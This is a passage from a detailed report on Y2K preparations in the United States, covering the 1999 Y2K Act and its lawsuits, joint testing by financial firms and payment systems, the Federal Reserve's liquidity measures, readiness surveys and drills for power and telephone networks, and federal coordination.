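So the wholesaler recovers at most $36,000 of its $100,000 loss. It might recover nothing if the vendor had offered a free fix in late 1999, because the Act excluded any loss that a plaintiff could reasonably have avoided using information it had or should have had. This gave vendors a reason to publicize their fixes and customers a reason to look for them.

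The Act also limited punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. Any plaintiff seeking them needed clear and convincing evidence. The Act capped them at $250,000 or three times the plaintiff's compensation, whichever was lower, but only for individuals worth no more than $500,000 and organizations with fewer than 50 full-time employees. The vendor in the example is too large to qualify. The cap did not apply if the defendant had specifically intended to injure the plaintiff.

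For class actions, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of many, the Act required that the defect be material for most members of the class. It also let defendants move many large class actions from state to federal court.

### The suits that followed

GAO's *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (2000) identified 95 suits that raised Y2K issues. Two dated from 1997, 51 from 1998, 41 from 1999 and only one from 2000. The true total was probably higher, since only two states could search their court records for such cases, but even several times as many would still have been a small number.

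Most plaintiffs in cases that invoked the Act wanted a vendor to pay to repair or replace a product. In one suit, hospitals that had paid about $300,000 or more each for a records system complained that the system's new owner would extend their support contracts only if they gave up their Y2K claims. In another, a law firm sued Nortel, which made telephone and voice mail systems. Nortel replied that the fault affected only how the year appeared on "five minor, insignificant reports". The case settled after a judge ordered mediation.

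Judges dismissed some early claims when customers had not yet suffered an identifiable loss, according to FindLaw's *Litigation Already Underway*. So ordinary law already allowed courts to reject some of the premature suits that Congress worried about.

The largest claims were against insurers. GTE, a telephone company, claimed $381 million from its property insurers for repair costs, and Xerox had estimated its own costs at $183 million. In a case involving Xerox, a New York judge ruled that the Y2K Act did not cover insurance disputes. The 1998 disclosure law did not require upgrades, but Kmart's insurers argued that they owed nothing because the retailer had upgraded its systems to comply with it.

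Of the 95 suits, 42 were recent enough to fall under the Y2K Act, and parties invoked it in 18. Defendants invoked it first in 15 of those, mostly to move a case to federal court, challenge a class action or require mediation. The hospitals lost their class action because they could identify at most 81 members and the judge held that the Act required 100. Eight cases had ended by the time of GAO's report, five of them in settlements. The only money judgment among the eight went to a supplier, Ericsson, which won $944,000 in back payments from Puerto Rico's power authority.

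Senator Patrick Leahy, who had asked for the count, concluded that big companies had mostly used the Act "to delay or sidetrack relief to consumers". Harris Miller, who led a technology trade group, told IT World Canada that the Act had spared companies a "legal firestorm". Leahy was right about who used the Act in court, but the count missed any dispute that ended when a notice letter led to a repair, and GAO had no data on how many people sent such letters. Miller's claim is harder to support, because the expected lawsuits depended on failures at the rollover and few serious ones occurred. The Act may have prevented some suits, but the lack of serious failures probably prevented many more.

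### Whether protection weakened the incentive to repair

Supporters of the Y2K Act argued that fear of lawsuits was slowing repairs. Congress stated in the Act's findings that people with technical skills were avoiding Y2K projects because of possible liability, and that lawsuits would divert money and engineers. Opponents answered that vendors had less reason to prevent failures they would not have to pay for. Clinton shared some of this concern. FindLaw's *Clinton-Congress Compromise Y2K Legislation to Muffle Litigation Fireworks Temporarily* quotes his promise to watch for misuse by companies that "did little or nothing to remediate".

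The Y2K Act preserved much of vendors' incentive to fix their software, because they could still be liable for whatever damages their contracts allowed, and the Act did not shield them from personal injury claims. It most restricted claims by people who had no contract with the vendor. For example, a shop that closed because its power company's software failed could not recover lost sales from the software's maker, though many state courts already applied a similar rule.

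A better criticism of the Y2K Act is that its main protections applied whether or not the defendant had tried to fix anything. A vendor that had ignored the problem got the same waiting period and the same limit on liability for economic losses as one that had worked on it for years. Congress could have required a good-faith effort, as it did elsewhere in the Act for small businesses, which could escape a fine for a first violation caused by a Y2K failure only if they had tried in good faith to prevent the failure. A similar condition for vendors would have rewarded repair, but courts would then have had to decide in each case how much effort was enough, and the Act was partly meant to avoid such disputes.

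Clinton signed the Y2K Act less than six months before the rollover, when most large organizations were already well into their repairs, so its benefit and harm were both limited. The 1998 Act came nine months earlier and had more time to influence how people worked.

Congress later used tools similar to those in the 1998 Act for other risks, although the similarity alone does not show that it copied them. A 2002 law on critical infrastructure protected information that companies voluntarily gave the government from freedom-of-information requests and from use in civil suits. A 2015 law on cyber threats combined liability protection with an antitrust exemption. Unlike the 1998 Act, which protected only statements made up to 14 July 2001, the 2002 law had no end date.

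## Banks and markets: joint testing and emergency liquidity

A bank could repair every program it owned, earn a satisfactory rating from its examiner and still be unable to complete a customer's trade in January 2000, because a trade passes through the computers of many firms. Patrikis (1998), a senior official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave a House committee the example of an American mutual fund that invests abroad. The fund places an order with a dealer, who may pass it to a foreign broker. The broker trades on an exchange that needs working telephone lines and current prices. The fund's custodian, the bank that holds its securities, relies on another bank in the foreign country. A depository records the new owner, and the money travels through more banks and a national payment system. The two main American payment systems, Fedwire and CHIPS, together moved about $3 trillion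 a day.

In January 1999 a company that supplied data to fund managers sent out tables with gaps and a wrong figure for the S&P 500 share index. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, part of the company's database ran on an old operating system that read a 9 as the end of a file and so left out the month's figures. Some customers did not hear about the fault for three weeks.

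### One trade through the industry test

American brokers, exchanges and clearing firms tested their systems together on six weekends in March and April 1999. The Securities Industry Association (SIA), the brokers' trade group, coordinated the test, and firms worked from scripts of orders with known correct results. Share trades then settled three business days after the order, so a trade on Wednesday, 29 December 1999 would settle on Monday, 3 January 2000. Suppose the script tells a broker to buy 1,000 shares at $50:

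1. On the first weekend, the broker sets its clocks to 29 December 1999 and enters the order. A "buddy firm" enters the matching order to sell, and the exchange's computer pairs the two.
2. Both brokers receive a report of the trade and check that the price, quantity and dates agree.
3. A clearing company works out what each firm owes and schedules settlement for 3 January 2000. A program with a date fault might reject the trade at this point.
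4. On the next two weekends, the firms set their clocks to 30 and 31 December and process the unsettled trade along with new ones.
5. On the fourth weekend, the clocks show 3 January 2000. The depository moves the shares to the buyer's broker, and $50,000 goes the other way. Both brokers compare their records with the expected results.

The last two weekends simulated later dates in January, for mutual funds and expiring options.

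Almost 400 firms took part, and the SEC (1999) put the cost at more than $100 million. The Journal of Accountancy lists 259,654 expected results. Firms got over 97% of them right, and most of the 6,868 wrong results had ordinary causes such as typing errors. Testers found only four Y2K errors, which affected about 50 results (0.02%). Some reports showed 1900 instead of 2000, according to ESJ's *Word from the Street* (1999). The four errors appeared while the clocks still showed December, probably when programs handled January dates. The SEC noted that none occurred on the simulated 3 January.

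Firms had repaired their systems beforehand, and 28 of them had rehearsed with 13 exchanges in July 1998, so the test was mainly valuable as evidence that separately repaired systems could work together. It was an expensive way to find bugs, at $25 million per Y2K error.

The test was weaker evidence about anything outside its script. LLRX, a legal research site, described it as less demanding than the uncontrolled tests that firms ran internally. LLRX also reported that the economist Edward Yardeni, who had told senators there was a 40% chance of a world recession in 2000, thought the test was much more than anyone else was doing. A one-day test of the New York Stock Exchange's bond trading system in February, with only 29 firms, had found two Y2K faults in that system.

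Most of the 8,300 registered brokers did not take part in the industry-wide test. They tested their connections with the exchanges and with the larger firms that processed their trades. The SEC proposed that any broker that still had a serious Y2K problem at the end of August 1999 either certify that it would fix the problem by 15 October or close its securities business.

Test results also went out of date if a firm later changed its software. Matt Chapman, who ran a company that supplied software to about 6,500 banks, recalled in Bloomberg Opinion that regulators barred banks from installing new systems between September 1999 and April 2000. Chapman counted on a rush of orders after the freeze, but banks kept the systems they had just paid to repair, and sales took years to recover. He also credited the joint testing tools with helping banks restart their systems after the attacks of 11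 September 2001. The securities industry still runs joint tests, and about 100 firms took part in one in October 2024, according to SIFMA's *Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test Archives*.

### Payments and regulators across borders

The Federal Reserve let American banks send dummy payments dated after 1 January 2000 through its systems, as American Banker's *Fed to Test Payment System Immunity to Year-2000 Glitch* describes. Payments between countries needed a separate test, because no single central bank controlled the whole route.

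The New York Clearing House, an American settlement company, organized a joint test on 12 and 13 June 1999 with 34 payment systems and networks in about 20 jurisdictions. IT World Canada's *Banks emerge unscathed from Y2K test* reports that the test simulated 3 and 4 January 2000, the first two business days of the year. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Participation of the Hong Kong Banking Sector in Year 2000 Global Payments* (1999) states that the city's 22 participating banks exchanged payments with ten countries in eight currencies and reported no Y2K faults.

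The Hong Kong banks handled 1,693 test payments, or about 77 each. That was enough to show that messages with the new dates could cross a border and arrive intact, but not how the systems would cope with a normal day's traffic. The authority said the test's main purpose was to promote confidence.

The ECB, the euro area's central bank, also reported no Y2K problems when it demonstrated its payment system in September. One country had to drop out because of a technical fault unrelated to dates.

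The Joint Year 2000 Council was an international body for regulators. Four international committees, for banking supervision, payment systems, insurance and securities, announced it in April 1998 after a conference in Basel that drew more than 200 executives from 52 countries. The council could not inspect banks or order repairs, and Patrikis, its first chairman, told Congress that it would not be a global regulator with sweeping powers.

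The council tried to show which countries were not preparing. It planned a web page for each country, listing the officials, regulators, payment systems and utilities responsible for Y2K work, and Patrikis wrote to almost 600 contacts in over 170 countries to collect the details. He expected investors to read a blank page as a bad sign. Exchanges and settlement systems could also post questionnaires about their progress and testing. The council met almost monthly and published guidance on testing, disclosure and contingency plans, so supervisors who started late could copy those who had started early.

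All this depended on people reporting their own progress, and many did not answer. When the SIA helped survey 650 foreign and international financial institutions in early 1998, only 12% replied, and only 22% of those, about 17 institutions, had working, tested systems. Patrikis admitted in June 1998 that there was far too little comparable information to make confident statements about the world's readiness. He took little comfort from some countries' claims that they were safe because they used a different calendar, since their software usually counted in conventional dates internally.

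### How fear could drain cash and credit

Even if systems passed their tests, there was a second danger that people would act on their fear of failures. The Senate committee warned that a loss of faith in banks or investments could throw the economy into turmoil even without a major Y2K disruption. Banks keep only a small part of their deposits as cash, so a bank with perfect software could run out if many customers made withdrawals in the same week. Officials tried to reassure depositors, but they also prepared in case that didn't work.

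Credit could dry up in a similar way. Securities dealers hold large stocks of bonds, which they finance mainly with overnight repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, the dealer sells bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back the next day at a slightly higher price, so it needs a new loan every day. Drossos and Hilton (2000), in *The Federal Reserve's Contingency Financing Plan for the Century Date Change*, explain that firms could test their own computers but could not judge those of their trading partners. The safest choice for each lender was to lend less around the new year. If enough lenders did so, a dealer could default even if all its computers worked. Peter Fisher, who managed the Fed's market operations, called this a possible "self-fulfilling prophecy".

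Lenders were already charging for Y2K risk in September 1999. Sundaresan and Wang (2006), in *Y2K Options and the Liquidity Premium in Treasury Bond Markets*, compared the rates at which banks in London offered to lend to each other for one month and for three. On 28 September the three-month rate was 0.13 percentage points higher. The next day, when three-month loans first ran to about the end of the year, the gap jumped to 0.68 points. The increase added nearly $140,000 to the cost of a three-month loan of $100 million. The jumps at the end of September in the previous three years were a small fraction of this size.

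### Extra notes and a standby loan

To prepare for withdrawals, the Fed planned to raise the stock of notes in circulation and in its vaults by about 14% by the end of 1999. Compliance Action's *More Cash, Anyone?* (1998) explains that the Fed would print notes early and then print fewer in 2000. As a last resort, it could delay destroying worn notes. The precaution was cheap because the Fed would have needed most of the extra notes eventually.

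When a bank orders notes, the Fed deducts their value from the bank's account at the Fed. Even with enough notes in stock, a national rush for cash would therefore drain the balances that banks use to pay each other, and overnight interest rates would rise unless the Fed replaced the money. It did this mainly by lending to dealers through repos. In August 1999 it lengthened the maximum term of these loans from 60 to 90 days and temporarily accepted a wider range of mortgage securities as collateral.

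For banks that still ran short, the Fed created the Special Liquidity Facility, which lent from 1 October 1999 to 7 April 2000. Yale Program on Financial Stability's *United States* contrasts it with the Fed's usual emergency loans, which were cheaper than borrowing in the market but required a bank to show that it had first tried to borrow elsewhere. Trying elsewhere could signal that the bank was in trouble. The new facility dropped that requirement and instead charged a penalty rate, 1.5 percentage points above the Fed's target for overnight loans between banks. A bank that provided enough collateral could keep the loan until the facility closed.

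The facility charged 1.5 percentage points more than the Fed's target rate, which came to 6.75% in October, 7% from mid-November and 7.25% in February. A bank that borrowed $10 million for ten days paid about $4,200 more than it would have at the target rate. About 70% of the comments on the Fed's proposal asked for a smaller penalty, and some warned that banks would wait to borrow until their problems were acute. The Fed replied that with a smaller penalty, banks might not bother to arrange their own credit.

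Borrowing peaked at only $1.2 billion, on 30 December. Officials had expected mainly small banks to need the loans, but on a few days when overnight rates rose late in the day, large banks also borrowed and re-lent the money at a profit, which helped to hold market rates down. Institutions borrowed for at least two consecutive days on 56 occasions, and the Fed took this as a sign that some sound banks had no cheaper source. In 2003 it redesigned its regular emergency loans in a similar way, charging a penalty rate and not requiring banks to try elsewhere first.

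### An option to borrow

Dealers could not use the bank facility, and banks would not promise to pass its loans on to them. So the Fed sold dealers options that gave the holder the right to borrow $50 million overnight, against acceptable collateral, at 1.5 percentage points above the target rate. The Fed sold the options in weekly bundles, called strips, at seven auctions between 20 October and 1 December 1999. Every successful bidder in an auction paid the lowest accepted price.

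The holder's saving on each loan is:

Saving = loan × (market rate − option rate) × days ÷ 360

If the market rate is below the option rate, the holder borrows in the market and the saving is zero.

A dealer who bought one strip on 3 November for the week of the rollover paid 16 basis points, or 0.16% a year, which comes to about $1,556 on $50 million for seven days. By the new year the target rate was 5.5%, so the option rate, 1.5 percentage points higher, was 7%.

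- If lenders demand 10% on 3 January, the dealer uses the option and saves $50 million × 3% ÷ 360, or $4,167, on that night's loan. After the cost of the strip, the gain is $2,611, and the dealer can use the option again the next day.
- If lenders ask for 6%, the dealer borrows from them and loses the $1,556.
- If nobody will lend, the dealer can still borrow from the Fed for $9,722 a night and avoid default.

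The third case was the main reason for the program. Between May 1991 and October 1999, repo rates never rose more than 1.45 percentage points above the target, so the options would have paid nothing even at the period's most strained year-end.

| Dates covered | Loans covered on each night, billions of dollars | Highest auction price, basis points | Price at the last auction, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
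| 23–29 December | 114 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 30 December–5 January | 223 | 16 | 2 |
| 6–12 January | 144 | 11.5 | 4 |

The usual total of $481 billion adds together three different weeks. Dealers could have borrowed at most $223 billion on any one night. Even that was more than the amount officials had first expected to sell across all three weeks, which was about $200 billion. They increased the amounts when early bids exceeded their expectations.

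Dealers paid a total of $6,074,104 for the options and used none of them. According to a companion case study by the Yale Program on Financial Stability, Fed officials had said in August that very low use would be a measure of success. Use would also have been low if the danger had never existed, so low use alone does not show that the options worked.

### Whether the options calmed the market

Drossos and Hilton used futures prices to track the premium that traders expected to pay for loans over the new year. It fell substantially when the Fed published the details of the auctions, after the first results, and again when the Fed added more auctions. Many dealers also told the Fed that the options had eased their anxiety. The timing is fairly good evidence that the options calmed the market, although Drossos and Hilton, who worked at the bank that ran the auctions, accepted that they could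 not separate the effect of the options from that of the Fed's other lending.

Sundaresan and Wang studied the effect on US government bonds. Investors accept a slightly lower yield on the newest Treasury notes because they are the easiest to sell. The gap between that yield and the yield on slightly older notes is a liquidity premium, which tends to widen when investors worry about getting cash.

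Researchers used the option prices to estimate how volatile dealers expected repo rates to be. In three of the seven auctions, expected volatility for the rollover week was about 2.5 times that for the week before. By the last auction, the ratio had fallen to 1.7. In earlier years, rates around the end of a quarter had been about twice as volatile as at other times, so by December dealers seemed to expect a calmer year-end than usual.

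The liquidity premium on Treasury notes fell as the volatility ratio fell. Sundaresan and Wang adjusted for the supply of new notes, the timing of Treasury auctions and the cost of short-term corporate borrowing. These factors alone explained about 37% of the variation in the premium, and adding the volatility ratio raised that to 66%. They concluded that the options helped lower the premium.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Sundaresan and Wang took the ratio from only seven auctions and interpolated linearly for the days between them. Anything else that steadily calmed investors between October and December, such as good news about repairs, could produce a similar pattern. The premium was also recovering from the 1998 financial crisis, though the result held when Sundaresan and Wang extended the data back to August of that year.

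Not every market was calm. Companies outside finance paid 0.32 percentage points more than the Treasury for one-month loans on 30 November and 1.16 points more on 27 December. The options protected dealers who had bonds to offer as collateral, but most companies borrowing this way had none.

Banks had little trouble at the rollover. Fed governor Edward Kelley called the faults "isolated and temporary" in American Banker's *Banks Report Smooth Y2K Coversion* (2000). The Senate committee's final report lists double billing by some credit card companies and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange.

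### The share boom of early 2000

Critics of the Fed have argued that its preparations contributed to the last stage of the boom in technology shares. The Nasdaq index rose by about 86% in 1999 and peaked in March 2000. In their view, the Fed supplied banks with large amounts of money before the rollover, some of it went into shares, and the market fell after the Fed took the money back. The Fed's decision in December to leave interest rates unchanged seemed to support this view. CNNfn's *Fed steady as Y2K looms* (1999) reported that the Nasdaq was soaring at the time, and suggested that the Fed did not want to disturb the economy with Y2K so close.

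The small size of the emergency programs counts against this argument. The unused options added no money, and the bank facility never lent more than $1.2 billion at once. The Fed's ordinary repos were much larger, but the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report to the Congress* (2000) attributes the need for them primarily to rising demand for cash. If customers withdraw $10 billion in cash and the Fed lends $10 billion, banks have the same balances as before and no extra money to lend to people buying shares.

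The Fed was also making credit more expensive. It raised its target rate four times between June 1999 and February 2000, by a total of one percentage point.

The critics have a better case on the timing of the rate rise. The Fed was already worried about inflation in December, but it chose a neutral statement, partly to avoid unsettling markets around the rollover. It raised rates at its next meeting, in February. Overnight rates were also slightly below the target around the new year, so banks had a little more money than the Fed intended. Y2K may have delayed a quarter-point rise by about six weeks, although the Fed had indicated in November that it did not expect to move before February. The delay could have helped share prices a little, but it cannot explain a boom that was well under way before the first option auction.

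## Electricity and telephone networks

Banks that passed the joint tests still depended on electricity and telephone lines they did not control. The two networks also depended on each other, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that a third of all electric power controls relied on public telecommunications. In April 1998, a failure unrelated to Y2K crashed AT&T's national data network, and one bank lost service at more than 1,000 cash machine sites.

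### Using the date and recording it

A power grid cannot store electricity, so generators must match demand from moment to moment. About 200 control centers managed this balance across North America's three grids. Klaus Ragaller, of the equipment maker ABB, explained in ABB Review (1999) that the basic mechanism does not normally use the date. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current drops, and certain generators respond by producing more. Electricity would keep flowing even if a control center's computers were off.

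Protection relays, which trip circuit breakers when a line short-circuits, were also fairly safe. They have to act very quickly, so their designers left out unnecessary functions or kept date handling separate from the critical ones. Most relays in service were not digital.

Digital controls in power plants were a bigger risk, often indirectly. A turbine's vibration monitor, for example, does not need the date to measure vibration, but it may date each measurement. If the date is wrong, the plant's control system may reject the measurement and show the signal as invalid. Without that important safety reading, an operator may have to shut down a turbine that is working normally. Some older operator workstations had worse faults that would have shut down the plant if left unrepaired. Regulations also required some plants, especially nuclear ones, to keep certain records, so an archive failure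 could force a plant to shut down even if its other equipment worked.

Telephone networks used dates mostly for administration. Judith List of Bellcore, a company that tested networks for telephone carriers, told the Senate committee that connecting a call involved little date information. But switches recorded when each call started and ended, including the year, so a call that ran past midnight at the rollover could produce a wrong bill.

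| Equipment | Use of the date | Possible result of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Generator frequency control | Usually none | None |
| Protection relays | None, or away from critical functions | Wrong date in a record |
| Monitors in power plants | Dating measurements, scheduling maintenance | Rejected reading, possible shutdown |
| Control center computers | Ordering alarms, archiving, scheduling | Confused operators, failure to restart |
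| Automatic load management | Switching large loads | Sudden change in demand |
| Telephone switches | Timing calls for bills | Wrong bill |
| Telephone maintenance systems | Scheduling work, expiring passwords | Staff locked out, gradual decline in service |

Small faults could still combine into a blackout. In Ragaller's example, a local power plant shuts down and a transmission line has to carry more power into the area. Operators would normally order another plant to produce more or put a parallel line into service. If a date fault has scrambled their alarms or cut their link to a substation, they may not act in time. The overloaded line then disconnects automatically, which overloads others. In July 1996, a similar cascade cut power to about 2 million customers in the western United States after a tree caused a short circuit and a second line failed at nearly the same time for an unrelated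 reason.

Utilities kept enough repair crews on standby for local failures, but not for failures in many regions at once. ABB therefore recommended computer simulations in which, for example, 10% of digitally controlled plants shut down within a day. The simulations showed whether the remaining generators would stabilize after a few seconds or oscillate more and more widely until they disconnected too. ABB sold equipment and advice to utilities, so it had reasons both to defend its products and to recommend more studies.

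### Monthly surveys of the power companies

The US Department of Energy had no authority to make utilities repair their systems. It asked the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body formed in 1968 after a blackout that affected almost 30 million people, to monitor their progress. NERC surveyed the roughly 200 organizations that ran the main grids, while trade associations collected reports from about 3,000 local distributors.

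In August 1998, 144 of the 200 took part, then 155 in September and 188 in October. By the November survey, about 98% of supply and delivery organizations were taking part, according to GAO. NERC encouraged participation by listing participants on its website, and Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Digest* reported that it planned to name the companies that stayed out.

Grid operators had completed an average of 28% of their repairs and testing by the third quarter of 1998 and 44% by November. About 46% of operators expected to miss the industry's June 1999 target, as did 20 of 66 nuclear plants. The Senate committee complained that NERC's optimistic summary did not match its own October figures, in which 34% of firms had no written plan.

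Progress then sped up, and on 3 August 1999 NERC announced in *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready* that more than 99% of critical elements were ready. Fewer than 3% of critical components turned out to have a Y2K problem, and most of the errors were nuisances such as wrong dates on displays.

The utilities reported these figures themselves, and GAO did not check their accuracy. The Senate committee compared self-reporting to letting students grade their own tests. Koskinen replied in his November 1999 testimony, published by International Information Programs, that students grading their own tests would all have reported full compliance long before. He added that government audits of selected power companies had found no major discrepancies.

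Koskinen's argument about the students fits the early surveys better than the final one, because by then a company that was still behind had more to lose by admitting it. Nuclear plants had the strongest outside check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed all 103 operating reactors by June 1999 and went back to 14 plants that summer.

The bigger weakness was in local distribution. Despite the 98% participation rate, about 73% of municipal distributors and 23% of cooperative ones had not reported their status in late 1998. Most of them bought their power from others, so a failure would probably have cut power to a town without threatening the grid.

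Even unverified answers could be useful if someone followed them up. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, reported that five of its fossil-fuel plants would miss the June target because it planned to repair them during maintenance shutdowns in November and December. These plants made up about 26% of its capacity. After GAO pointed out the risk, the authority moved the work at three of them to June.

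### The drills of April and September 1999

NERC told utilities to plan for losing 10% to 15% of generation, all wired voice and data links, and part of their control center systems. Its first drill, on 9 April 1999, rehearsed the loss of communications.

About 200 major utilities in the United States and Canada took part in a Y2K drill. At American Electric Power (AEP), which served 3 million customers, operators pretended to have lost part of the company's telephone, microwave and fiber-optic network. AEP (1999) describes how 35 employees at power plants, substations and dispatch centers made about 80 calls to each other and to neighboring utilities, using radios, cell phones and leased telephone lines that did not connect to the main system.

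Across the industry, 2,000 employees and 22 regional coordinators took part in the tests and found many problems. Donelan (1999), in *Testing backup communication systems between operators*, passed on the lessons to internet network operators. Some emergency contact lists had wrong telephone numbers, and some radios could not reach every site until engineers moved their antennas. Staff had not learned to use newly installed equipment. Backup channels became congested when too many people called at once, and a few backup systems did not work at all.

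The second drill ran overnight on 8–9 September, a date chosen because some old programs used 9999 as a code for the end of a file. It was much larger than the first, with 15,000 employees from 400 to 500 utilities taking part at more than 1,000 plants and substations, according to Kentucky Living's *Passing The Y2k Test* (1999). AEP ran ten scenarios. In one, its main control room lost all communications, and staff at a backup center had to take over and record power plant readings by hand. AEP found minor communications problems, and a utility in western Kentucky found a noisy radio that needed repair.

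Both drills tested whether people could keep the grid balanced after losing their usual information, the situation most likely to turn a small fault into a blackout. Supervisors announced imaginary failures while the real equipment kept running on its normal clocks, so the drills did not test whether a date fault would cut off electricity. Utilities had tested equipment separately by setting its clock forward, but they could not safely do this to a whole working grid. The drills exposed wrong numbers and dead radios nearly nine months before the rollover. But a scripted drill could not show how operators would cope with hundreds of unexpected alarms, or whether there would be enough repair crews.

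### Joint tests by the telephone companies

Telephone companies were slow to organize a joint response, partly because they feared lawsuits and were reluctant to help competitors. In July 1997 the Network Reliability and Interoperability Council (NRIC), which advised the Federal Communications Commission, warned that connected carriers had to make compatible repairs, but it did not propose an industry-wide plan. In March 1998 Senator Jon Kyl urged the commission to have NRIC assess the whole network, and that summer the commission assigned it the task under AT&T's chief executive, Michael Armstrong.

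Eight local carriers had already formed the Telco Year 2000 Forum. They expected to save time and money by sharing tests, according to a release in Verizon's archive, and hired Bellcore to coordinate the testing. Between July 1998 and January 1999 they connected switches and other products in laboratories and moved their clocks forward. The Senate committee reported 1,700 tests of 82 products from 21 suppliers, covering functions such as emergency calls, data services and network management. The tests found seven problem areas, and engineers had fixed five by the time the committee reported.

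An industry standards body, the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions, then tested connections between local, long-distance and wireless carriers. The tests covered four date changes, including those into and out of 29 February 2000. RCR Wireless' *Telecom Alliance Finds No Anomalies in Y2K Testing* describes how they also simulated mass calling. *ATIS/CTIA Testing Shows No Y2K Bugs* (Gregson, 1999) reported more than 825 tests and no Y2K problems. A separate test of international connections made 465 calls with no date faults, though Computerworld's *Limited global telco test finds no Y2K problems* (1999) stressed its small scale.

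These tests were closer to the feared failure than the power drills, because the equipment processed dates in 2000. But Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1998) pointed out that nobody could rebuild the entire public network in a laboratory, so the final proof would have to wait for the rollover.

NRIC combined such results with carriers' reports on their own progress. By the end of June 1999, the major carriers, with more than 98% of American telephone lines, had finished more than 98% of their preparations. *Telephone carriers* (Jackson, 1999) quotes an NRIC official who called the risk of failure "minimal". The council also found that nobody had gathered information on testing between internet providers and the main internet networks. It reported this in June, but by mid-October a large provider and a major network were still only planning a test, according to *Voluntary trial recommended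 to the FCC* (1999).

### Precautions for the night

ABB had recommended running extra generators below full output so they could quickly replace a plant that failed. It also suggested generating more power near cities so that long-distance lines would carry less. Utilities put staff with backup radios at power plants and important substations. The Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), a federal agency that sells and transmits hydroelectric power, had nearly 450 employees at more than 90 sites, according to WAPA (2000).

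Nuclear plants relied on outside electricity to run their safety systems, with diesel generators as a backup. NIRS, a group critical of nuclear power, warned that every reactor would face the same challenge on the same day and petitioned for more backup power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused because it considered seven days' fuel for the generators sufficient. A spokesman noted that the generators at Florida's Turkey Point plant had run for several days after a hurricane in 1992, though this was limited evidence about a simultaneous failure at many plants (International Information Programs reported both positions). Despite the Commission's refusal, many plants planned to store extra fuel.

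Time zones gave both industries some warning. Telephone companies tracked the date change westward from the Pacific, a routine they had practiced on 9 September (Bell Atlantic, 1999). About 30% of American electricity control and management systems ran on Greenwich Mean Time, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Officials Cautious, Upbeat on Y2K Prospects*, so they reached 2000 five hours before midnight in New York.

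Telephone companies also had to worry about congestion on networks that had no Y2K faults. If millions of people picked up their phones at midnight to check for a dial tone, some would hear nothing because the exchange was busy, and they might assume that Y2K had caused a failure. GTE asked customers not to do this and reported little congestion.

### What happened at the rollover

Electricity and telephone service continued almost everywhere. Several North American utilities had trouble synchronizing the clocks in their control center computers. The Senate committee's final report also lists a 30-minute power cut in Carson City, Nevada, and a three-hour loss of long-distance service in parts of Montana, but the committee could not confirm that Y2K caused every incident on its list.

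The faults at American nuclear plants were all in support systems. EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K* (2000) lists seven affected reactors:

- Four reactors, at Indian Point, Nine Mile Point and Millstone, briefly lost computers that tracked the weather.
- At Palo Verde, a clock for noncritical displays failed to synchronize with navigation satellites.
- At a plant in Arkansas, the computers that recorded who entered radiation-controlled areas failed, so staff kept the records by hand until a software fix.
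- At Pilgrim, a display did not show monthly trends for about two minutes.

Two other reactors had shut down unexpectedly in the 30 hours before midnight. Officials blamed a transformer at Limerick in Pennsylvania and a turbine at Catawba in South Carolina, though Catawba's owner was still investigating the cause a day later. For Japan, the Senate committee lists a substation failure at the Onagawa nuclear plant and faults in several Tokyo Electric systems, one of them involving the position of control rods, which regulate a reactor's power.

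The uneventful rollover to 2000 was only a partial test of the power grid. Umpleby (2001) recounts a report that electricity use was only a third of normal because companies had switched off so much equipment. That figure seems low for a winter night, but some power equipment did fail, and other plants could easily cover for it because demand was down. The rollover was not a strict test of the readiness surveys either, since most of the faults that utilities had found would not have cut off power. A company that exaggerated its progress could still have kept supplying power.

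Billing was disrupted more than basic service. Hundreds of customers in Knoxville, Tennessee, received utility bills due in January 1900 or 2099, and about 8,500 telephone customers around Champaign, Illinois, got statements that appeared to be a century old. Some of the problems came from the precautions. Charlotte's 911 emergency system broke down during Y2K testing on 29 December. In Milwaukee, a software update to prepare Ameritech's systems for 2000 introduced so many errors into the telephone directory's government listings that the company agreed to reprint them and deliver them by hand.

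## Coordination between governments and monitoring of the date change

Power companies and telephone carriers tracked progress in their own industries, but somebody also had to compare industries, press the slow ones and notice those that nobody was tracking. President Clinton gave this job to the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which had almost no formal power outside the federal government.

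### A council without authority over companies

*Executive Order 13073* (Clinton, 1998) directed federal agencies to give the Y2K problem their "highest priority attention". John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, could ask agencies for information and staff, and each department had to send the Council a representative with authority to commit its resources. The order told agencies only to "cooperate" with the companies that ran banks, telephone networks and power plants. Koskinen could not inspect a company or order it to repair anything.

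Koskinen describes the Council's early days in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*. Its members spent an afternoon identifying areas outside the federal government where computer failures would seriously harm the country. They listed 25, from electricity and finance to chemicals and water treatment. Koskinen then asked national trade groups to organize the work in each area with a federal agency. Many of the groups protested that they lobbied and wrote policy papers but never ran operations.

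The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem lists the main partnerships, including these:

| Sector | Industry partner | Federal partner |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Air Transport Association | Department of Transportation |
| Electricity | North American Electric Reliability Council | Department of Energy |
| Oil | American Petroleum Institute | Department of Energy |
| Medicines | National Association of Chain Drug Stores and others | Department of Health and Human Services |
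| Telecommunications | Network Reliability and Interoperability Council | National Communications System |

The trade groups already had membership lists and some trust among their members, so the Council did not have to build its own network. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) reports more than 25 working groups with over 250 partner organizations.

### Why the Council relied on persuasion

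The Senate committee thought there was too little time for new regulation, except in industries the government already supervised closely, such as finance. Small chemical producers had no such close supervision. A formal inspection program would also have been hard to run, because companies' progress changed so fast that most information about it was out of date when it appeared.

Koskinen relied heavily on people's wish not to look unprepared. In July 1998 the Council and the National Governors' Association invited every state's Y2K coordinator to a meeting. Koskinen expected any governor without a coordinator to appoint one quickly. He told governors, mayors and company presidents that they did not need to understand the problem and only had to ask "how are we doing on Y2K?" at every senior staff meeting.
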